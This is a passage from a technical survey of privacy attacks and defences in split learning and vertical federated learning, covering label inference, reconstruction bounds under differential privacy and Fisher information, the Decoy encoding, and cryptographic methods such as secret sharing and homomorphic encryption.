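where K is the number of classes and ε now sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. With two classes and ε = 0.5, it keeps 62% of labels and flips the rest. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent and the hospital recovers a training label of "fraud" perfectly. The chance that the claim really is fraudulent is 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.340), or about 15%. Unlike gradient noise, the flip happens once, so watching more rounds doesn't help the hospital to undo it.

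Sun and colleagues' attack scored about 0.75 against this defence as well, and they concluded that it had failed. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, reply that such results don't contradict the method's guarantee, which limits an attacker's advantage over the Bayes classifier, the best possible predictor that doesn't use the person's own label. If a certain pattern of procedures is fraudulent 80% of the time, anyone who knows this can guess "fraud" for a patient with that pattern and be right 80% of the time, even if the insurer deletes that patient's label. Wu and colleagues are right about what the method promises, but the hospital may have learned the pattern only by taking part in the training. An insurer that wants to keep the pattern secret needs a different defence.

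Sun and colleagues propose training the joint model to reduce the distance correlation between embeddings and labels. This lowered their attack's AUC to about 0.5 while the joint model kept nearly all of its accuracy. But the insurer's top model could still predict the labels from those embeddings, so they still contained information about the labels. A hospital with some labelled records could try to train its own top model, an attack that Sun and colleagues did not test.

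*LADSG* (2025) combines gradient substitution, label anonymisation and anomaly detection. Jiang and colleagues suggest secretly renaming the classes, which defeats LEA unless the attacker has a few labels or can recognise a class by its size.

The insurer can also take over more of the network's layers. When Liu and colleagues moved the cut three layers towards the input, model completion fell from 53% to 26% on CINIC-10, but only from 96% to 94% on MNIST. The joint model for CINIC-10 remained as accurate as before. They acknowledge that this change may make the hospital's records easier to reconstruct.

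## Defences: limits on reconstruction and ways to hide the intermediate output

A data owner can use several defences to reduce what an attacker learns from the intermediate output. The table sorts them by whether they still work if the attacker gains a given piece of background knowledge.

| Defence | Attacker learns the encoder | Attacker gets known pairs | Attacker learns how the secret data is distributed |
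|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a proved limit | Survives | Survives | Survives, if the owner allowed for it |
| Reshaping and a secret rotation | Fails | Fails with enough pairs | Survives in the ideal case |
| Splitting the data among servers | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Training or tuning against known attacks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Splitting the data has a different weakness, which is that the servers might collude.

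### Why surviving known attacks sets no limit

Many proposed encoders belong in the bottom row. Some switch off random activations (dropout), some are trained against a network trained to reconstruct the input (adversarial training), and others keep more layers on the owner's device. Their designers then run a few attacks and report that the reconstructions are poor.

A privacy guarantee requires a reconstruction error that no attacker can get below, but testing one attack shows only that the best attacker does at least as well as that attack. Suppose a hospital trains its encoder against a fixed decoder, and the encoder learns to flip the sign of every number it outputs. The decoder now fails, but an attacker who trains a new decoder on the changed encoder will recover everything the old one could. Adversarial training normally updates the decoder along with the encoder, but it still tests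 only one decoder design.

Dropout may also fail to prevent reconstruction if the device sends several numbers per pixel, because the surviving numbers may still determine the image. In language models, using the output of a deeper layer seemed to be a partial defence until attackers replaced gradient descent with a token-by-token search. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, cite InstaHide and NeuraCrypt as further examples of encodings that seemed private until someone designed a better attack.

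### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much an output can depend on any one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for outputs that exceed the bound set by ε. The inequality holds whatever the attacker knows, including the procedure and everyone else's records.

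The amount of noise needed to hide one patient's record depends on what the owner releases. A model trained on 10,000 patients barely changes when one record changes, so a little noise can hide the difference. The same applies to the directions that PCA finds. A map with one point per patient is much harder to protect, because each point depends mainly on that patient's record.

In split inference, the dataset is a single record, so differential privacy requires any two patients' X-rays to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, anyone who sees the output can correctly guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%, of the time. This limits the provider's diagnosis as well as the attacker, so if half the patients had pneumonia, no model could classify more than 73% of the patients correctly from these outputs.

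Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, conclude from the proof by Carlini and colleagues that strong differential privacy is incompatible with useful encodings of single records. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026) report experimental results consistent with this in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*. They trained a joint model for two parties that each held part of every CIFAR-10 photograph and added noise to their own embeddings. After 100 passes through the data, the model classified 10.3% of images correctly at ε = 1, compared with 10% for guessing, and 28.2% at ε = 10.

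### Reconstruction robustness

The meaning of a particular ε is hard to judge, so Balle and colleagues translated it into a limit on reconstruction. Suppose an informed adversary has some prior idea of what the target record looks like. Let κ be its best chance of guessing the target to within a chosen tolerance without seeing the output. A procedure has *reconstruction robustness* γ if no attack raises that chance above γ. For an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure,

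γ ≤ e^ε κ + δ.

This limit becomes useless quickly if the attacker has only a few candidates. With ten equally likely candidates, κ is 10%, and at ε = 2 the limit is already 74%. Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, use a tighter limit that applies when the owner adds Gaussian noise to the output:

γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + Δ/σ).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, Δ is the largest distance one record can move the output before noise is added, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table compares the two limits for ten candidates and δ = 10⁻⁶.

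| ε | General limit | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 20% |
| 8 | None | 60% |
| 16 | None | 92% |
| 32 | None | 99.95% |

A much larger ε can be safe when the attacker has to search a huge space. If the secret is a string of 20 random digits, κ is 10⁻²⁰. With δ = 0, even ε = 20 raises the attacker's chance of guessing it to only about 5 × 10⁻¹².

Cummings and colleagues extend reconstruction robustness to their weaker attacker, who knows only about the population. This attacker makes one guess, and the evaluator compares it with either a randomly chosen record or the most similar record in the dataset. The second comparison suits an attacker who doesn't care whose record is exposed.

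### Noise on a single encoded record

Strong differential privacy ruins most encodings of single records, so Maeng and colleagues aimed for a weaker guarantee. Their encoder may reveal which of two known patients an X-ray belongs to, but it must prevent an attacker from reconstructing an unknown X-ray accurately. They assume the attacker knows everything about the encoder except the random noise.

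The hospital sends v = f(x) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² on each number. Let J be the Jacobian of f, the table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The *Fisher information* in v about x is

I(x) = JᵀJ / σ².

The Fisher information matrix I is large when small changes in the record change the output noticeably relative to the noise. Averaging its diagonal over the d numbers in the record gives the leakage L = Tr(I) / d. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the mean squared error of any *unbiased* attack is at least 1/L. An attack is unbiased if its guesses average to the true value, whatever that value is.

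Real attackers have no reason to be unbiased. Suppose the record is a single number, the encoder passes it on unchanged, and the noise has variance 4. Then L = 1/4, and an unbiased attacker's error is at least 4. But an attacker who knows that the values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 can ignore the output, guess 0 every time, and get an error of 1. Guessing the output divided by 5 lowers the error to 0.8.

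Maeng and colleagues therefore proved a second limit, which holds for every attack:

mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average L + P).

P is the information in the attacker's prior knowledge, again averaged over the numbers in the record. For a bell curve with variance 1, P = 1, so the limit is 1 / (1/4 + 1) = 0.8. The attack in the example reaches this limit exactly. This error should be compared with the error of 1 from prior knowledge alone, so the output removed a fifth of the attacker's error. A hospital that quoted the unbiased limit of 4 would make the encoding sound five times safer than it is.

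Resending the same encoding with fresh noise weakens the protection, because Fisher information adds up over independent copies. Four noisy copies of the same number would reduce the limit from 0.8 to 1 / (4/4 + 1) = 0.5. If the encoder is fixed, the hospital can avoid this by storing the noisy encoding and resending it.

The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, which was 92.7% without noise. The last column gives the accuracy with three adjustments added: training with noise, compressing the activations before sending them, and rewarding the encoder during training for a strong signal relative to the noise.

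| Split point | 1/L | Noise alone | With adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| Early | 100 | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| Middle | 10 | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| Middle | 100 | 12.9% | 84.3% |
| Late | 10 | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Late | 100 | 33.5% | 87.6% |

Later splits need less noise for the same L, so depth helps here. The values of 1/L are useful for comparing settings, but they are not realistic errors. If pixels run from 0 to 1, any guess in that range has a mean squared error of at most 1, so a 1/L of 100 cannot be the actual error.

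The weakness of the general limit is that the owner has to estimate P for real images. If the owner underestimates what the attacker knows, the limit is too high, as happened in one CIFAR-10 test where an attack's error fell below it. Photographs also fill such a thin part of the space of possible images that P isn't well defined for them, so Maeng and colleagues first added noise to every image to blur the distribution. The limit then applies to the noisy image. In the tests where the limit held, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, so an attacker who recovered the original photograph perfectly, but none of the noise, would still have an error of 0.25² = 0.0625. That is about the same error as guessing a grey square for a clean photograph.

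The limit is also an average over patients, so an unusual record may leak more. The hospital can compute L for each record before sending it and hold back the ones that leak too much.

### Encoders that discard information

The limit from Maeng and colleagues falls to zero when the noise does, even if the encoder throws away most of the record. Hwang and colleagues corrected this by treating each direction in the data separately. In place of the average leakage, they use the whole matrix:

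mean squared error ≥ (1/d) Tr((E[I] + S)⁻¹),

where S is the matrix version of the attacker's prior information.

Suppose a record has two independent attributes with variance 1. The encoder multiplies the first by 10, drops the second, and adds noise with variance 1. The information is 100 for the first attribute and 0 for the second, an average of 50. The older limit is 1/(50 + 1) ≈ 0.02, which suggests that the attacker might recover the whole record. The new limit is ½(1/101 + 1/1) ≈ 0.505, which is correct, because the attacker learns the first attribute almost exactly and nothing about the second. Without noise, the new limit is still 0.5.

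An average reconstruction error of 0.5 could hide a much lower error on one sensitive attribute, such as a patient's HIV status. The owner should check the error for each sensitive attribute as well as the average.

For an encoder without noise, the limit is above zero only if the encoder ignores some direction for every record. Trained networks rarely ignore a direction completely, so Hwang and colleagues also treated directions as lost if their strength was below a ten-thousandth of the strongest. The resulting numbers are more informative but are no longer proven limits, because an attacker with precise activations could amplify a weak, noiseless signal.

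In Hwang and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack had an error below the new limits. For deeper splits, the attacks' errors were well above the limits. They can't tell whether this is because depth protects images in a way that the limits don't account for, or because their attacks were too weak.

They also suggest reporting the logarithm of the ratio of the prior-only limit to the actual limit. In the one-number example this is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, and it would be 0 if the output revealed nothing. This measure is easier to interpret than raw error on images such as MNIST digits, where an attacker can get a fairly low error by drawing any white squiggle on a black background.

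### How large the privacy budget can be

For datasets and trained models, owners would like to use as little noise as possible. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, worked out roughly how little is enough to prevent reconstruction. They use a version of differential privacy called *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which has one parameter, ρ. For every two datasets that differ in one record, and every α > 1, it requires

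D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα.

D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A ρ of about 1.05 implies ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

The proof rests on a simple accounting of information. The output can carry at most ρ nats of information about the target (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and an accurate copy of a record with d numbers takes a number of nats roughly proportional to d. If the record follows a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, the limit works out to

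relative squared error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d),

where 1 is the error of always guessing the average. At ρ = d/100, the attacker's error is at least 98% of that baseline. At ρ = d it could fall to 14%, and at ρ = 3d to 0.2%.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues then showed that an attack becomes possible around ρ = d, at least for linear regression with noise added to the trained weights. At the exact trained weights, the gradients from all the records and from the penalty on large weights sum to zero. The attacker, an informed adversary, can compute every gradient except the target's, and the missing gradient must point along the target's record. Noise in the released weights blurs this direction, and the relative squared error shrinks in proportion to d/ρ. The scores assume that the attacker can tell an image from its negative and knows roughly how large a typical record is.

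The number of pixels can overstate d. If all the records lie in a space of s dimensions and the attacker knows that space, reconstruction becomes possible around ρ = s. The attacker can estimate the space by running PCA on the records it already has. Suppose a hospital trains on X-rays of 12,288 pixels with ρ = 1,000. If d is the number of pixels, the lower limit on the attacker's error is 85% of the baseline. If 500 directions account for all the variation between X-rays, the lower limit is under 2%.

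In experiments on photographs, the same transition appeared at around ρ = d for elephants and pandas and at around ρ = s for frogs and trucks. When the attacker used only ten directions for the frogs and trucks, the error stopped falling, since ten numbers can't describe a photograph.

A privacy budget that prevents reconstruction can still expose particular facts in a record. With ρ = 100, the output may carry up to 144 bits about one patient, which is far too few to reconstruct an X-ray but enough to reveal a diagnosis, an age and a pacemaker. Membership inference becomes feasible once ρ is well above 1. A large budget therefore makes sense only if the owner is worried about reconstruction of the whole record and not about disclosure of particular facts in it.

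### Hiding a record only among similar ones

Standard differential privacy makes a note about angina hard to tell from any other note, including one about a broken wrist. Margaryan and Gupta propose *Ball differential privacy*, which requires the same inequality only when the two datasets differ by replacing one record with another within distance r. The attacker may learn roughly where the record lies but should struggle to tell it from its neighbours.

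For the simple classifiers studied, the necessary noise is proportional to r. These classifiers were trained on embeddings, and r was set from the distances between records with the same label. The table gives accuracy at ε = 2.

| Dataset | r at the median distance | r at the 95th percentile | Standard differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 (customer questions) | 63.6% | 52.2% | 27.1% |
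| CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| MNIST | 83.6% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 62.1% | 60.7% | 56.3% |
| AG News | 86.2% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

The columns have the same ε but don't offer the same protection. When r is the median distance between same-label pairs, half of those pairs are further apart than r. Their protection weakens with distance. With a simple choice of noise level, records five times as far apart as r have an effective ε of 10 instead of 2. This guarantee doesn't hide labels at all. The limit on reconstruction applies only to an attacker that has already narrowed the target down to one ball.

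Margaryan and Gupta note that if the owner computes r from private records, that computation needs protection too. The method adds noise to the trained classifier, so it doesn't protect the embeddings from a database host that receives them.

### Reshaping the data instead of adding noise

Decoy, an encoding by Segalini and colleagues, is for data owners such as a hospital that wants forecasts from public air quality data without revealing its daily admissions. It first removes the clues that a secret rotation would leave visible, then rotates the data.

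| Stage | What the hospital does | Clue it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts a simple prediction based on air quality | Linear link to the public inputs |
| Gaussian reshaping | Replaces each value according to its rank, so that the values follow a bell curve | Skew, and the highest and lowest possible values |
| Whitening | Rescales the data to vary equally in every direction | Directions of greatest variation |
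| Secret rotation | Multiplies every record by one secret orthogonal matrix | Which coordinate is which |
| Radius removal | Divides each record by its length | How unusual the record is |

For example, if air quality predicts 60 admissions and the hospital had 75, the first stage outputs the difference, 15. If 15 is higher than 84% of such differences, the second stage converts it to 1.0, because 84% of a standard bell curve lies below 1. The last stage divides a record such as (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8).

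The hospital can undo every stage except the last. When it decodes a prediction, it substitutes the average length, which adds little error because Gaussian vectors with many entries all have nearly the same length. The relative error is about 6% with 8 numbers per record and under 2% with 32.

The proof assumes that reshaping works perfectly, so that the data forms an exactly round Gaussian cloud. Such a cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the provider's data is consistent with many sets of secret values, one for each rotation and each way of reassigning the lengths. The provider makes one guess per record, and that guess can't be close to all the alternatives at once. Segalini and colleagues proved that any attack has a mean squared error of at least Var(Y), the error of always guessing the average, on at least one of these sets. This holds even if the provider knows the distribution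 of the secret values.

However, an alternative counts in this proof if each of its values has the right distribution, even if its relationship to the public inputs is implausible. In one alternative, heart admissions might fall whenever pollution rises, and a provider that knows the medical literature could reject it. The windows in the experiments also started one time step apart, so neighbouring windows shared 31 of their 32 values. A provider that knew this could reject alternatives in which the shared values disagreed. Either kind of knowledge might reveal the rotation, and the theorem doesn't cover an attacker that uses it.

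The tests used four versions of Decoy, which differ in how they reshape the data. Range-only attacks did no better than guessing the midpoint against the rank-based version and one with an autoencoder. Against a version with a variational autoencoder, which reshapes the data less reliably, the normalised error fell to 0.79 on the heart sounds. Removing the radius mattered most. Without this step, the error for the autoencoder version fell to 0.73 on heart sounds and 0.44 on road traffic.

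Predictions usually stayed useful. On the finger movement data, one type of predictor was as accurate with the autoencoder version as with SiloFuse. A fourth version, based on a network that can be inverted exactly, was unstable because decoding sometimes magnified small errors in the prediction.

Real data is not exactly Gaussian after reshaping. Suppose the first of two coordinates follows a bell curve, and the second equals the first or its negative with equal probability. Each coordinate then follows a bell curve and the two are uncorrelated, so the reshaping and whitening stages make no further changes. But the points form an X, and rotating the X reveals the angle of rotation. After radius removal, the points collapse into four clusters that reveal the angle even more clearly.

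The experiments showed a milder form of this problem. If records of 32 numbers were Gaussian, their lengths should vary by about 12.5% of the average, but the measured lengths varied by 19% on one of the brain datasets and 45% on heart sounds. The range-only attack can't detect these departures from a Gaussian distribution, but independent component analysis or matching against similar records might exploit them.

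With enough known pairs of original records and their outputs, the provider can defeat Decoy, because Decoy applies one fixed rule to every record. On the finger movement data, two leaked series helped the provider no more than knowing their average. With 128 leaked series, the autoencoder version of Decoy was as exposed as SiloFuse.

### Splitting the computation among servers

Cryptography can hide the intermediate output from the attacker entirely. In *secret sharing*, the data owner, such as a hospital, splits each number into random pieces and sends each piece to a different server. Suppose all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The hospital splits 7 into 61, 82 and 64, which add up to 207, and splits 5 into 30, 47 and 28, which add up to 105. Each server sees only random-looking numbers. To add 7 and 5, each server adds its own two pieces, getting 91, 29 and 92. These sum to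 212, so the answer is 12. The servers can also multiply, but they have to exchange messages to do so, and a neural network needs a great many multiplications.

Jin and colleagues apply this to vertical federated learning. Each party runs its own encoder and splits the embeddings among three servers, and the label holder likewise splits the labels. The servers jointly train the top model, adding noise to each update before applying it. No server sees an embedding or a label, so attacks that need them cannot work.

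The protocol assumes that all parties and servers are honest-but-curious and that no two servers collude. Jin and colleagues argue that separate companies would risk legal trouble and damage to their reputations by cheating. Stronger versions of the building blocks would also protect against a server that departs from the protocol.

The three protocols limit overhead by using secret sharing only for the top model, which was a single layer in the tests. Two of them freeze the parties' encoders. The first secretly shuffles the records before each pass, and the second replaces shuffling with noise correlated from one step to the next. The third also updates the encoders. It sends each party a noisy gradient for the whole batch, from which the party estimates the gradients for its own records. The reported figures are for one batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images on a simulated fast local network, with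 encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

| Protocol | Time per batch | Data exchanged per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoders, secret shuffling | 14.9 s | 474 MB |
| Frozen encoders, correlated noise | 14.6 s | 454 MB |
| Updated encoders, correlated noise | 132.8 s | 6,221 MB |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches. With frozen encoders and correlated noise, one pass through them would take about an hour and a half, and the servers would exchange 177 gigabytes. With updated encoders, it would take over 14 hours, and the servers would exchange 2.4 terabytes. These times exclude the time the servers spend preparing random numbers in advance. Updating the encoders raised accuracy by less than three percentage points in these tests, so most users would probably prefer to freeze them.

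### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

Secret sharing needs several independent servers, but a hospital may have only one provider. With *homomorphic encryption*, the hospital encrypts its data under a key that it keeps, and the provider adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. The provider returns an encrypted answer, which the hospital decrypts. The hospital needs to trust only the encryption and its own handling of the key. In vertical federated learning, the parties also have to agree on who holds the key, because the key holder can decrypt everything it receives.

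Computing on encrypted data is far slower than computing on unencrypted data. Nonlinear steps are especially difficult because the provider has to approximate them with additions and multiplications. Segalini and colleagues consider both homomorphic encryption and secret sharing too resource-intensive for outsourced training. Jin and colleagues' results suggest an exception when most of the network can run on the owners' machines.

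With *trusted hardware*, the provider's processor sets aside an area of memory that the provider's own software can't read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program running there. The hospital checks the statement, then sends encrypted data that only that program can decrypt. The program computes on the decrypted data, so it doesn't need encrypted arithmetic. However, the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and attackers who control the machine may still learn something from the computation's timing or pattern of memory use.

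### What the final output still reveals

All three methods hide the intermediate values, but someone has to receive the result. An insurer with the model's weights could still infer a patient's admissions from a confidence score, even if every earlier step ran under encryption.

A trained model can reveal who was in its training set, so Jin and colleagues add noise as well as splitting the data. A membership attack reached an AUC of 0.68 on a model trained without protection, but no more than 0.52, which is close to guessing, with their protocols at ε = 8. The servers add the noise to a sum over many records, so much less is needed than when each party adds noise to its own embeddings. At ε = 1, after 100 passes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.7% with secret shuffling, compared with 10.3% for noise on the embeddings.

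The protection still reduces accuracy. After 20 passes at ε = 8, the model with secret shuffling classified 73.7% of images correctly, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training. Some of that gap comes from freezing the encoders, which ordinary training updates.

The noise protects patients whose records helped train the model, but it doesn't protect a new patient when the insurer requests a prediction about her. If the parties compute that prediction without secret sharing, the insurer receives her embedding, so they would have to repeat the secret-shared computation for every claim. Even then, the insurer could solve for her admissions from an exact score, so the hospital would also have to insist that the insurer receive only the predicted class or a score with noise added for that prediction.
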